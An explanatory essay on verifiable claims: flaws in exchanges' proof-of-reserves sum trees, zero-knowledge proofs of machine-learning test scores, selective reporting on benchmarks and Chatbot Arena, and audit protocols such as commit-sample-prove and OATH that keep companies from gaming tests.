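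Step 2 includes the two balances separately because hashing only their sum, as Maxwell's original design did, lets the exchange understate its debt. Chloe cannot check Dev's balance because she does not know his ID or random number. The exchange could therefore tell Chloe that Dev had 0, and tell Dev that Chloe had 4, so that both calculated a sum of 8. By doing the same one level up, it could publish a total debt of 8 instead of 20 and still pass all four customers' checks. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) recommended the corrected version and noted that the flawed one was still the most common in the industry.

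Two years later, Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji (2022), in *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges*, found that several high-profile exchanges had implemented their proofs incorrectly. Some systems shortened hashes to 8 bytes, and some did not guarantee that each customer had a unique ID. Without unique IDs, an exchange can show the same leaf to two customers who each have 5 bitcoins, and report a debt of 5 when it owes 10. The security firm Hacken also found that a flaw in the first version of a zero-knowledge proof from the large exchange Binance could have let someone add fake customer debts without outsiders noticing. Programmers can fix all of these faults.

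Even a correct sum tree reveals Dev's balance to Chloe and the exchange's total debt to everyone. Provisions hides both. The exchange publishes a commitment to each balance, adds the commitments without opening them, and proves in zero knowledge that no balance is negative and that its coins cover the total. Dagher and colleagues designed Provisions for exchanges with 2 million customers, where one machine could build the proof in a few hours. *Notus* (Xin, Haghighi and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 Binance was using zero-knowledge proofs for about 45 million customers. These proofs protect customers' privacy, but the exchange still supplies the list.

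### What the total leaves out

Suppose a thief takes 4 bitcoins, so the exchange holds 16 and owes 20. The exchange replaces Dev's leaf with an empty one and publishes a root with a total of 16. Ana, Ben and Chloe check their leaves and find them correct, and the addition is right. The exchange appears able to repay everyone, and only Dev is in a position to notice the omission.

An exchange may also have debts that do not belong in a tree of customer balances, such as bank loans and unpaid salaries. If it holds 20 bitcoins and owes 20 to its customers and 6 to a bank, it can be insolvent even if the tree is complete. Kraken's *Proof of Reserves* page covers "in-scope" balances. In its June report, Kraken (2025) included customers' margin, futures and staked balances as well as their ordinary holdings, but not what it owes anyone else.

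An exchange can also overstate its assets. An exchange with 16 bitcoins can borrow 4 for a day, prove that it controls 20, and return the 4 the next morning. Dagher and colleagues point out that the ability to sign with a key does not imply ownership of the coins. They offer an extension that exposes two exchanges using the same address, as long as both run their proofs on the same block of the blockchain. It does not expose a loan from a lender that doesn't run an exchange. Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LPOR* that their newer design doesn't prevent short-term borrowing either.

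Investor-advocate staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors of US public companies, warned investors in *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) that proof of reserves reports are not audits and provide no "meaningful assurance". The accountants' procedures probably do not address the exchange's liabilities, and a reader would not learn whether the exchange had borrowed its assets. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the exchange's managers decide what the accountants check. Kraken, which has used this kind of engagement, says in *What is Proof of Reserves?* that no formally accepted rules define a proof of reserves audit.

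A snapshot of reserves can go out of date within a day. On 20 February 2025 Bybit, another large exchange, reported about $17.47 billion in assets against $16.3 billion in customer deposits. The next day North Korea's Lazarus Group stole about $1.5 billion of ether, leaving a shortfall that Unchained put at $385 million. Bybit refilled its ether reserves within 72 hours with help from trading firms and rival exchanges, according to a company release carried by AAP. *Crypto Exchange Bybit Fully Closes Ethereum Gap* (Devitt, 2025) reported that an audit by Hacken on 23 February supported the chief executive's statement that Bybit again fully backed client assets. If such help is a loan, it raises the reserves but also creates a debt that the tree omits, because the lender has no leaf in it.

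Hacken got the list of Bybit's addresses from Bybit's management and then looked for transactions that confirmed control. Relying on management for the list is less worrying for assets than for debts, because leaving out an address makes an exchange look poorer, while leaving out a debt makes it look richer.

Exchanges' practices still vary widely. Bybit (2025) published its 29th proof-of-reserves report in December 2025, with reserves above 100% of customer balances for all the major coins it covered. Wise's (2026) *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years* reported in November that Crypto.com had not published one since December 2022. Crypto.com still said it was working with the audit firm Mazars. Blockworks' *Are Exchanges Falling Short on Proof of Reserves Efforts?* reports that Mazars had paused its proof-of-reserves work after the FTX collapse because of concerns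 about how the public understood the reports.

A company's balance sheet can fill some of the gap, because it includes bank loans and other debts outside the tree. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) compared four companies' blockchain holdings with their balance sheets and found them consistent for only two. A mismatch doesn't prove that money is missing, since outsiders may not know all of a company's addresses.

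### How customers find omissions

An exchange that drops Dev's leaf takes the risk that Dev will check. Suppose each customer checks with probability *q*, independently of the others and of whether the exchange has left them out. One omitted customer fails to check with probability 1 − *q*, so the probability that all *m* omitted customers fail to check is

(1 − *q*)^*m*

If 1% of customers check, an exchange that omits 69 accounts has about an even chance of escaping detection. With 200 omissions the chance falls to about 13%, and with 500 it is under 1%. These chances do not depend on the total number of customers, so a small share of checkers can expose omissions even at a very large exchange.

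The chance of detection doesn't depend on the size of the balances either, which helps a dishonest exchange. At the same 1% checking rate, it could drop ten accounts and escape detection about 90% of the time, and ten very large accounts might be enough to hide its losses. Dagher and colleagues expect customers with more at stake to check more often, which would make dropping large accounts riskier.

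The chance of catching an omission depends on how many customers check that they were included. Kim and colleagues assume that between 0.01% and 0.1% of customers check when they have to run a cryptographic script. At those rates, an exchange that omitted 100 of its 10 million customers would have a 1% to 9.5% chance of being caught. Their own design publishes a readable table of anonymous entries, and they calculate that the chance would rise to 99.4% if 5% of customers checked. They did not measure any of these rates, so it is unknown whether an easier check would attract fifty times as many people.

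### When the exchange knows who will not check

The formula fails if the exchange can choose whom to omit. Customers usually fetch their proofs from the exchange's own website, so the exchange can record who has ever asked for one. An account whose owner has not logged in for five years is fairly safe to omit. If the exchange omits only people who will never check, *q* is zero for that group, and no one will detect the omissions, however many there are.

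Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) puts numbers on less perfect prediction. In its model, 5% of customers know how to check and a fifth of them do, so 1% check overall. The table gives the number of accounts that an exchange could omit with a 90% chance of escaping:

| Share of capable customers the exchange can avoid | One complaint exposes it | It takes 50 complaints |
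|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4,122 |
| 90% | 105 | 41,183 |
| 99% | 1,054 | 411,795 |

The right-hand column covers the case where nobody believes the first few complaints. Jump Crypto does not present the most extreme figures as realistic, but the pattern follows from the formula. An exchange that can avoid 99% of the people who might check cuts the effective *q* from 1% to 0.01%, so it can omit about a hundred times as many accounts.

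An exchange could also cheat by delaying its answers. If it took 24 hours to answer a request for a proof, it could restore the balances of everyone who asked, build a new tree, and pass every check while almost all the other deposits were missing. Publishing a dated root before anyone asks would prevent this, because the exchange could not then change the list behind it. But the exchange could still tamper with a customer's balance between checks. In an example from Xin and colleagues, it cuts a balance from 1,000 to 1 and restores it before the customer next looks. Their system, Notus, links each customer's successive records, so a later check also exposes earlier tampering.

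Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues suggest private information retrieval, which lets a customer download an entry without the exchange learning which one. Jump Crypto suggests, among other measures, sending proofs to every customer automatically and having auditors open accounts while posing as ordinary customers. These measures make active customers harder for the exchange to tell apart, but they do little to protect an account whose owner has died or forgotten about it, because the exchange can see years of inactivity in its own records.

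A customer who finds her balance missing may also struggle to prove it. Her balance is a number in the exchange's database, and the exchange can say that she withdrew the coins or never had them. Someone with a grudge could also make a false complaint. Dagher and colleagues think cryptography cannot settle such disputes while customers log in with passwords instead of signing their orders, and that a solution will probably require legal regulation. Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues propose sending a signed receipt for every transaction to the customer's email or phone, which would at least give her some evidence.

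### From depositors to borrowers and authors

The same method could help with the lender that dropped 2,000 difficult loans from its test file. Suppose the lender had to publish a tree with one leaf per loan, and each missing loan belonged to a different borrower. Those borrowers know they had loans, so any who checked would notice the omission. If each had an independent 1% chance of checking, the probability that none of them noticed would be about two in a billion. Borrowers have less reason to check than depositors, but even with a 0.1% chance each, the omission would go unnoticed only about 13.5% of the time.

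Letting people check that their own records are included would not help against the lender that made up 8,000 applicants, because there is nobody to check the invented records. Exchanges mostly avoid this problem because a fake customer with a positive balance only adds to what the exchange owes. Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues limit their method to cases where the company has no incentive to inflate the total, but a lender proving its model's accuracy has an incentive to add easy cases.

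Omissions are harder to detect in training data. An AI developer could publish a tree with one leaf for each document it trained on and let authors look up their own work. If a novelist searches for her book and finds nothing, she can't tell whether the developer never used it or used it and left it off the list. Chloe knows the exchange owes her 8 bitcoins because she deposited them, but the novelist took no part in any copying and may not know it happened.

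In the formula, *q* therefore has to be the probability that an omitted person both checks and can recognise the omission. Depositors who check can nearly always recognise it. For authors with no other evidence, *q* is zero even if they all check. If one author in a thousand had independent evidence, and all of them checked, a developer that left out 200 books would escape detection about 82% of the time.

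Authors' evidence is unlikely to be independent, so a developer that left out 100,000 books could escape detection, even though on the same assumption it would almost certainly get caught. A leaked file list could expose all the books at once, but without a leak, perhaps no author would have any evidence. A website owner may have a log of the developer's software downloading a page, but the developer may not have trained on everything it downloaded.

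Publishers that license their archives to a developer are in a better position, because they know what they delivered. But the developer has little reason to leave their work off the list unless it pays them according to use. It has much more reason to leave out work it took without asking, and the owners of that work are the least likely to know it was taken.

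## A proved benchmark score on a chosen test set

A developer can prove one score and keep bad test results to itself without the risk an exchange takes when it leaves a depositor off its list. The depositor might check the list, whereas nobody outside the company expects to see the developer's other results.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a general tool for proving a test score for almost any kind of model. Earlier papers had mentioned proving accuracy as a possible use of zero-knowledge proofs. The paper addresses two kinds of cheating. A developer might advertise a score that none of its models achieved, or it might earn the score with one model and serve customers another, for example by testing a version tuned for safety and then selling a more capable version without the tuning.

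### From a model to a proved score

The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer converts the model to a standard file format, and software turns the file into an arithmetic circuit. The software also makes a proving key, which can be enormous, and a small verification key for readers.
2. The developer picks a dataset, runs the model on it in the ordinary way, and records each input and output.
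3. For each input, the developer proves that the model gives the recorded output. Every proof includes a hash of the model's parameters, so a reader can see that all the answers came from the same model.
4. The developer bundles the proofs with the correct answers. Anyone can verify the proofs and calculate the accuracy.

South and colleagues call the bundle a "verifiable evaluation attestation", although it rests on proofs and needs no signed statement from an outside party. A customer who later doubts an answer can ask for a proof that the same model produces it. The proof shows that the developer has a model that can give that answer but, as South and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't quite show that the developer used it the first time.

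A plain bundle reveals every output, and a rival could train a copycat model on them. To prevent this, the developer can add another proof that hides the outputs and releases only the accuracy. But a single accuracy figure hides differences that a reader could discover from the outputs, such as a face-recognition system working much better on white men than on other people.

South and colleagues tested eight small models. The times below are for a single output:

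| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | 13 KB | 715 KB |
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 21 KB | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older design for text) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.07 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
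| nanoGPT (a tiny language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

Checking a proof takes little computation for all of these models, but the computation needed to make one grows quickly with model size. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and nanoGPT needs a separate proof for each one. At 46 minutes per token, a test of 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take 16 days if the developer made the proofs one after another. Memory was an even tighter limit than time. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that ezkl, the toolkit South and colleagues used, ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine once the model was 512 numbers wide. The smallest version of GPT-2 is 768 wide.

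South and colleagues acknowledge that the proof takes a lot of computation and reveals the general design of the model. They also warn that the attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", because a developer could train a model to do well on the chosen benchmark and little else, serve exactly that model, and pass every check.

### What provers can handle now

In 2025, language models of a useful size still took too much computation to prove. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a faster and more specialised system, at 388 seconds for a full run of a Llama-2 model of the same size, with a 183 KB proof. Even small models remain slow to prove without a graphics processor. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026)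 reports an average of 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens through the smallest GPT-2 on 32 processor threads.

Costs have since fallen a long way. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, which costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Proving a test of 500 questions, with 4,096 tokens for each question and its answer, would therefore take about 13 hours and cost $32. The proofs would fill about 71 GB, and a reader with one processor core would need a little over two and a half hours to check them.

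Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters, so they suit models whose parameters are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the parameters. By Solberg's account, it proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. It processes 1,024-token sequences at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 processor. By default, each proof checks one generated token, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. At this rate, proving the answers to 500 such questions would take about 77 minutes.

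Both systems run their proofs on a version of the model rewritten to use only whole numbers, because ordinary models use rounded decimals whose last digits vary from machine to machine. The proved score is the rewritten version's score. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the rewritten versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test, a small gap but large enough to reverse a close ranking.

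*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the rewriting by recording the real run and proving a random sample of its steps. This method tolerates some cheating. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be acceptable to a customer who wants to know whether a provider has switched to a cheaper model, but it is much too loose for a test score, because changing one token can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

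Many current tests ask a model to browse the web or run code. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover only the model's own computation, so a dishonest provider could invent tool outputs. Song explicitly leaves the truth of those outputs out of scope. But for plain question-and-answer tests, cost is no longer a good reason for a developer to refuse a proof.

### What the reader still takes on trust

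Suppose a developer publishes a valid proof that its model answered 73.8% of 500 questions correctly. A careful reader would still have to ask:

- Who chose the 500 questions, and from what?
- Are the answers in the key right?
- Does the test measure the ability the developer claims?
- How many other results did the developer get and not publish?

If the test set is public, anyone can compare the published questions with the ones in the proof, so the developer cannot drop the hard ones unnoticed. The developer can still choose which public benchmark to report, and it may have known the questions in advance. If the test set is private, the reader sees only a commitment to the questions. South and colleagues say that a score on a private benchmark is "information-free in a vacuum", but that it can help compare two models on the same hidden questions.

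A proof also doesn't show that the answer key is correct, only that the model's answers agree with it. Suppose 25 of the 500 answers in the key are wrong. A model that gets every question right scores 95%, while a model that has learned the key's mistakes scores 100%. If the mistakes are unrelated to any model's behaviour, they lower most scores by similar amounts and have little effect on the ranking, except near the top. Mistakes that resemble one model's own distort the ranking far more, and they are likely when a developer uses its model to help write the key, even if nobody intends to cheat.

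Specialists can estimate the answer key's error rate by rechecking a random sample of it. If they find 10 mistakes among 200 answers from a large test, the rate for the whole test is probably between 3% and 9%. They have to see the questions, so a developer with a private test set would need to open part of its commitment to them.

Whether a test measures the claimed ability is harder to settle. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They trained a model with different shares of Arena data in the training mix and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts in the same style. As the share rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A proof of the 49.9% score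 would have been valid, but would have misled a reader who took the score as a measure of general ability.

### The best of twenty scores

The number of withheld results matters even when the questions, the answer key and the test are all good. Suppose a model would correctly answer 70% of all possible questions of some kind. The developer draws 20 separate random test sets of 500 questions each, runs the model on all of them, and publishes only the best score.

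Scores vary because some sets happen to contain more questions that the model can answer. For a true accuracy *p* and a test of *n* questions, the standard deviation of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 2.05 percentage points.

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected published score is therefore 70 + 1.87 × 2.05, or about 73.8%. The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of tests:

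| Tests run | Best score, 500 questions each | Best score, 5,000 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| 20 | 73.8% | 71.2% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 71.6% |

Longer tests help more than the modest gains in the left-hand column suggest, because they reduce the random variation in scores that a developer can exploit by selecting the best of several attempts. With 5,000 questions, even 100 attempts raise the developer's score by only 1.6 points.

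The proof of the 73.8% score is valid. The model answered those questions, every question is genuine, and each test set was a fair draw when the developer made it. But the list of results is incomplete, and the statement in the proof covers only one test.

A difference of nearly four points is enough to change a ranking. Suppose a rival has a better model, with a true accuracy of 72%, and honestly tests it once on 500 questions. The weaker model would score higher about a quarter of the time if its developer also tested once, but nearly four times in five if its developer published the best of 20 results.

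The time proofs take does not discourage a developer from running many tests and reporting only the best score, because only the winning run needs a proof. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same text. Running all 20 tests without proofs would therefore take less than half as long as proving one of them.

With the withheld scores, the reader could average all 20 tests, which together contain 10,000 questions, and the result would usually fall within about 0.9 points of the true 70%. A reader who knew only that there were 20 tests could still expect the reported score to be inflated by almost four points.

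### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also test many models on the same test set and put forward the one that scores best. Developers could do this on Chatbot Arena because the site did not require them to publish the scores of unreleased models. Singh and colleagues counted these models from January to March 2025. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including the image leaderboard, and Google had 10.

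Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers also tried the method themselves by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. They say the two scores for the identical model lie within each other's margins of error. They put the benefit of selection at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and say it disappears as new votes arrive. They also argue that helping a developer find the variant people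 like best is good.

LMArena is right that the 17-point difference is ordinary noise, but noise alone is enough for selection to inflate a score. With a margin of error of about 21 points, as in the Cohere test, the best of 27 equally good models would on average appear about 21 points too high. More votes per model would reduce the margin, which probably explains part of LMArena's lower figure. Singh and colleagues' simulated figures deserve less weight. Their text gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, and LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily.

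Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could count the private variants but not see their final scores. Some of any gain would also have reflected real quality, because if the variants differ in quality, the highest-scoring one is probably both better and luckier than average.

Llama 4 also raised the problem of a developer testing one model and releasing another. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the publicly released version to the site. South and colleagues' method would have revealed the difference, because the hash in a proof for the leaderboard entry would not have matched the released model, but it would not have revealed the other 26 variants.

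In its reply, LMArena planned to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark which models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the site would label the winner's score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes after release. New votes are a sound remedy because the luck that made a variant win does not carry over to them. In the 20-test example, running the winning model on another 500 random questions would give an expected score of 70%. But the site would need to count only the new votes, because pooling them with an equal number of old ones would leave about half the inflation. A developer could also avoid the label by testing only 10 variants, and would still gain about 16 points on average from equally good models at the same margin of error.

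The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) of the site now called Arena shows that it revises its methods in public. In May 2026 Arena began correcting for two biases in one source of votes, and in July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using votes cast on or after 1 July. The entries from late April to October record new models and scoring changes, and link to a public list of retired models. They do not include the number of private variants behind a published score.

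### Registering a test before the run

A developer could instead announce each test before running it. It would publish a dated entry in a public register, containing the exact scoring rule and commitments to the model and the test set. After the run, it would add the score and the proof. The commitments keep the model and the questions secret, but anyone can count the entries. If a developer registered 20 tests and reported one score, readers could see that 19 results were missing.

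Fixing the scoring rule in advance prevents another way of inflating the score. Suppose the model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly and gives no usable answer to 30. Its accuracy is 70% if the 30 count as mistakes and 74.5% if the developer leaves them out. Leaving them out raises the score more than picking the best of 20 tests does. A valid proof can use either rule, so a developer that waits until after the run to choose can pick the one that gives the higher score.

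Registration does not reveal unregistered runs. The developer can try all 20 test sets privately, register the one with the highest score, and run the model on it again. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, it will score 73.8% a second time. The register then shows one entry with one result and a valid proof, as it would for an honest developer.

Medical researchers register drug trials for much the same reason, but a trial involves hospitals, patients and ethics committees, so it's difficult to run one in secret. A private benchmark run may involve one employee and leave no trace outside the company. A register could require the developer to declare that it had never run the model on the test set before. To hide earlier runs, the developer would then have to make a false statement rather than just leave them out. A leaked log could later expose the false statement,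 but the declaration alone would not reveal the runs.

Registration is much stronger when someone else controls part of the test. The developer cannot practice on questions that nobody knows until the model is registered, and an outsider who holds the questions can count the attempts. Chatbot Arena can already count attempts because every vote passes through its systems. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant a developer submits and limit how many each developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena could enforce both rules without cryptography, but they would not cover tests that developers run on their own computers before submitting anything.

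## Choosing the test data after the model is fixed

An auditor who chooses the test data can also choose when the developer first sees it. Suppose a regulator sends the lender 10,000 past loans made by other banks, with their outcomes, before the lender has committed to a model, and asks it to prove how many outcomes its model predicts correctly. The lender could commit to a program that looks up those 10,000 outcomes in a stored table and guesses at random for any other loan. It could then prove 100% accuracy on the regulator's loans. The loans are all real, the regulator picked them fairly and none is missing, but the program is useless for lending.

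Now suppose the lender has to commit to the program before the regulator draws 10,000 loans at random from a million. About 100 of them will be in the table. The coin is right on about half of the other 9,900, so the proof will show an accuracy of about 50.5%.

Luck and colleagues showed that trained models can have the same fault. One model passed with over 99% accuracy on an audit set known beforehand but scored under 30% on fresh data from the same population.

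A company can also adapt to a known test by fixing only what the test checks. Meta runs a public library of the ads on its platforms, which regulators can search for scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that came up. The deletions may have done some good, but the regulators' searches no longer gave a fair picture of the ads that people in Japan were seeing.

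### What the proof shows and what the auditor wants

Luck and colleagues give separate names to passing a test and being good in general. For accuracy, the two properties are:

- *f*(*M*, *S*) is true if the model *M* gets at most a stated share of the audit set *S* wrong.
- *F*(*M*) is true if *M* would pass the same check on a new audit set, drawn at random from the population, with a probability above some chosen value *p*.

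A proof establishes *f* only for the set *S* named in its statement, but the people who rely on the audit want to know whether *F* is true. The stored table makes *f* true and *F* false. If the limit is 5% mistakes, the table passes on the set it stores and almost certainly fails on a fresh one.

Standard statistical tests do little to close this gap. Luck and colleagues used them to check whether the training data and the audit data came from the same population, and the tests did not reliably expose the bad models.

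### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for checking hidden models and judged six at least partly vulnerable. They mainly asked whether the developer has to commit before seeing the audit set.

Three schemes that prove accuracy got a conditional verdict. Their designers do not say when the developer sees the test data, but they suggest using public datasets, which a developer can study for as long as it likes.

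Three more schemes are vulnerable because they leave the choice of data to the developer. Confidential-PROFITT proves that a decision tree is fair on its training data, but relies on the developer to commit to that data honestly. In P2NIA, the developer generates an artificial dataset from its own records and sends it to the auditor with the model's answers. Confidential-DPproof proves that the developer used a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person, but the privacy guarantee depends on the records the developer supplies.

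The remaining three schemes resist the problem. In a 2022 design by Daniel Kang and colleagues, the developer commits to the model, and the client commits to the test set so that it can't swap in harder questions later. Both also put down a deposit. The client reveals the questions only after these steps, and a developer that cannot prove the promised accuracy loses its deposit. The other two, OATH and FairProof, check a model's behaviour on its customers' own queries.

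Even these three schemes, as published, prove claims only about the data they check. Luck and colleagues accept that the cryptography in the earlier work is intact. One of them, Nicolas Papernot, helped design both Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof, so the criticism does not come only from rivals.

### Commit, sample, prove

The repair that Luck and colleagues propose has four steps:

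1. The developer commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws *n* cases at random from the population, with their correct answers, and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer runs the model on these cases and proves in zero knowledge that the committed model gets at most a set share of them wrong.
4. The auditor checks the proof, and accepts or rejects the model.

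The commitment in step 1 stops the developer from switching to a table of answers after seeing the cases.

Step 3 can use almost any existing proof system. Luck and colleagues say that two of the conditional schemes, for decision trees and for image-recognition networks, would work without changes. The developer may train the model however it likes, on real or invented data, because the auditor tests only the trained model.

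The order of the steps is what makes the statistics work. Once the model is fixed, each random case is like a toss of the same weighted coin, which comes up "mistake" with a probability equal to the model's true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the share of mistakes in the sample can stray from that rate. The chance that it strays by *d* or more is at most

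2 exp(−2*nd*²).

If the developer sees the cases before it fixes the model, the coin-toss comparison fails and the formula says nothing.

Suppose the auditor wants a true error of at most *t*. Rejecting every model whose measured error exceeds *t* would be unfair, because a good model can be unlucky in the draw. The auditor therefore accepts a measured error of up to *t* + *d*. This rule can go wrong in two ways:

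- It rejects a good model, with a true error of *t* or less. For that to happen, the sample has to overstate the error by more than *d*.
- It accepts a bad model, with a true error above *t* + 2*d*. For that to happen, the sample has to understate the error by more than *d*.

Each has a probability of at most 2 exp(−2*nd*²). With *n* = 10,000 cases and a margin of *d* = 0.02 (two percentage points), this bound is 2 exp(−8), or about 0.0007.

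If the regulator wants the lender's error to be at most 5%, it draws 10,000 loans and accepts the model if the model makes no more than 700 mistakes. A model with a true error above 9% would almost certainly fail. A model between 5% and 9% could pass or fail, and the lender has no grounds for complaint either way. Halving the margin to one point takes four times as many loans, because the formula contains the square of *d*.

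The formula has to hold for every possible error rate, so its margin is wider than accurate models need. An exact calculation for error rates near 5% gives about the same assurance with a margin of 0.8 points. The regulator could then accept up to 580 mistakes and rule out a true error above 6.6%. An auditor should use the exact calculation because it needs fewer test cases, and each case requires a correct answer and adds to the work of the proof.

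The 0.0007 bound applies to one attempt. If a developer submits 100 bad models and the auditor draws a fresh sample for each, the bound on the chance that at least one passes rises to about 6.5%. The auditor therefore has to count attempts, for example with a public register of tests.

### Small groups

A model can pass on the whole population and still fail a small part of it badly. If self-employed fishermen are 1% of borrowers, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 of them. The table gives the margin for groups of different sizes if the auditor accepts a 0.001 chance of each kind of mistake. The last column assumes a limit of 5% mistakes and shows the highest true error that the audit fails to rule out:

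| Group's share of borrowers | Cases in a sample of 10,000 | Margin *d* | Highest true error not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1.9 points | 8.9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 6.2 points | 17.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 19.5 points | 44.0% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 61.6 points | No limit |

An accepted model could thus be wrong about nearly half the fishermen. Exact calculation lowers the bound here too, but not enough. If the model makes five mistakes on the 100 fishermen, the auditor can rule out only a true error above about 15.6%, about three times the rate in the sample.

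The auditor can do much better by sampling the group separately. A sample of about 9,500 fishermen would give a margin of two points. The auditor would need to draw 950,000 borrowers at random to get that many. Separate sampling requires a list that records who belongs to the group, and a group with enough members. Of the lender's 12,000 past loans, only about 120 would be to fishermen. The regulator could check all 120 and know exactly how the model did on them, but would still be uncertain how it would do on the next fisherman who applies.

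Fairness audits need even larger samples, because they compare two groups and each has its own sampling error. A common measure is demographic parity, the difference between the rates at which a model gives two groups a favourable answer. In Luck and colleagues' version, the auditor accepts a measured gap of up to *t* + 2*d* and can conclude that the true gap is at most *t* + 4*d*. The chance of each kind of mistake is at most 4 exp(−2*md*²), where *m* is the number of people from the smaller group in the sample.

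With 5,000 people from each group and a 0.001 chance of a mistake, the true gap could exceed the limit by 11.5 points. If the smaller group supplies only 1,000 of the 10,000 people, the gap could exceed the limit by almost 26 points. If it supplies only 100, the excess could be 81 points, and the audit provides practically no information about fairness.

### Audits on customers' own queries

An auditor can avoid guessing who the customers will be by waiting for them to turn up. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, designed a fairness audit that checks the decisions a company has actually given its customers. It has three phases:

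1. The company commits to its model and proves that it is fair on a calibration dataset, which the company may choose itself.
2. Each customer sends a signed query and receives a signed answer. The customer then sends the auditor a hash of the query and answer, which works as a commitment to both.
3. The company proves that the gap between the groups, over all the logged queries, is below the limit. The auditor then picks an equal number of queries from each group at random. For each one, the company proves that the committed model gives the recorded answer and that the record matches the customer's hash.

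A company that picks flattering calibration data can pass phase 1, but the unfairness will show up in phase 3. Customers barely notice the audit because phase 2 takes about a quarter of a second and requires no zero-knowledge proof.

The random checks in phase 3 look for tampering. Suppose the company wants to make the gap look smaller by an amount *e*. It can alter answers in either group, and the two effects add up, so it must alter at least a share *e*/2 of the records in one of the groups. If the auditor checks *v* records from that group, the chance that it misses every altered one is at most

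(1 − *e*/2)^*v*

With 3,800 records from each group, or 7,600 in all, a company that shifts the gap by one point has a probability of at most 5.34 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in 190 million, of escaping detection. For a shift of a quarter of a point, the probability is at most 0.86%. These limits do not depend on how many customers the company has, just as the chance of exposing a dishonest exchange did not depend on its size.

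Checking 7,600 answers from a simple statistical model took about 84 minutes on a laptop. For ResNet-101, an image-recognition network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimated an average of 9.7 seconds per query over a million queries, or about 112 days in total. Proving every answer separately would have taken about 17 years. Proof systems have become much faster since then, but checking a sample will still take less computing than checking everything.

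In the commit-sample-prove protocol, Luck and colleagues estimate an error rate from a sample, so their margin of error is larger for small groups. In OATH, the company computes the gap over every logged query, and the sample is used only to check whether the log is honest. The gap therefore has no sampling error, but it describes only the people in the log. The log leaves out future applicants and people who never applied because of the lender's reputation.

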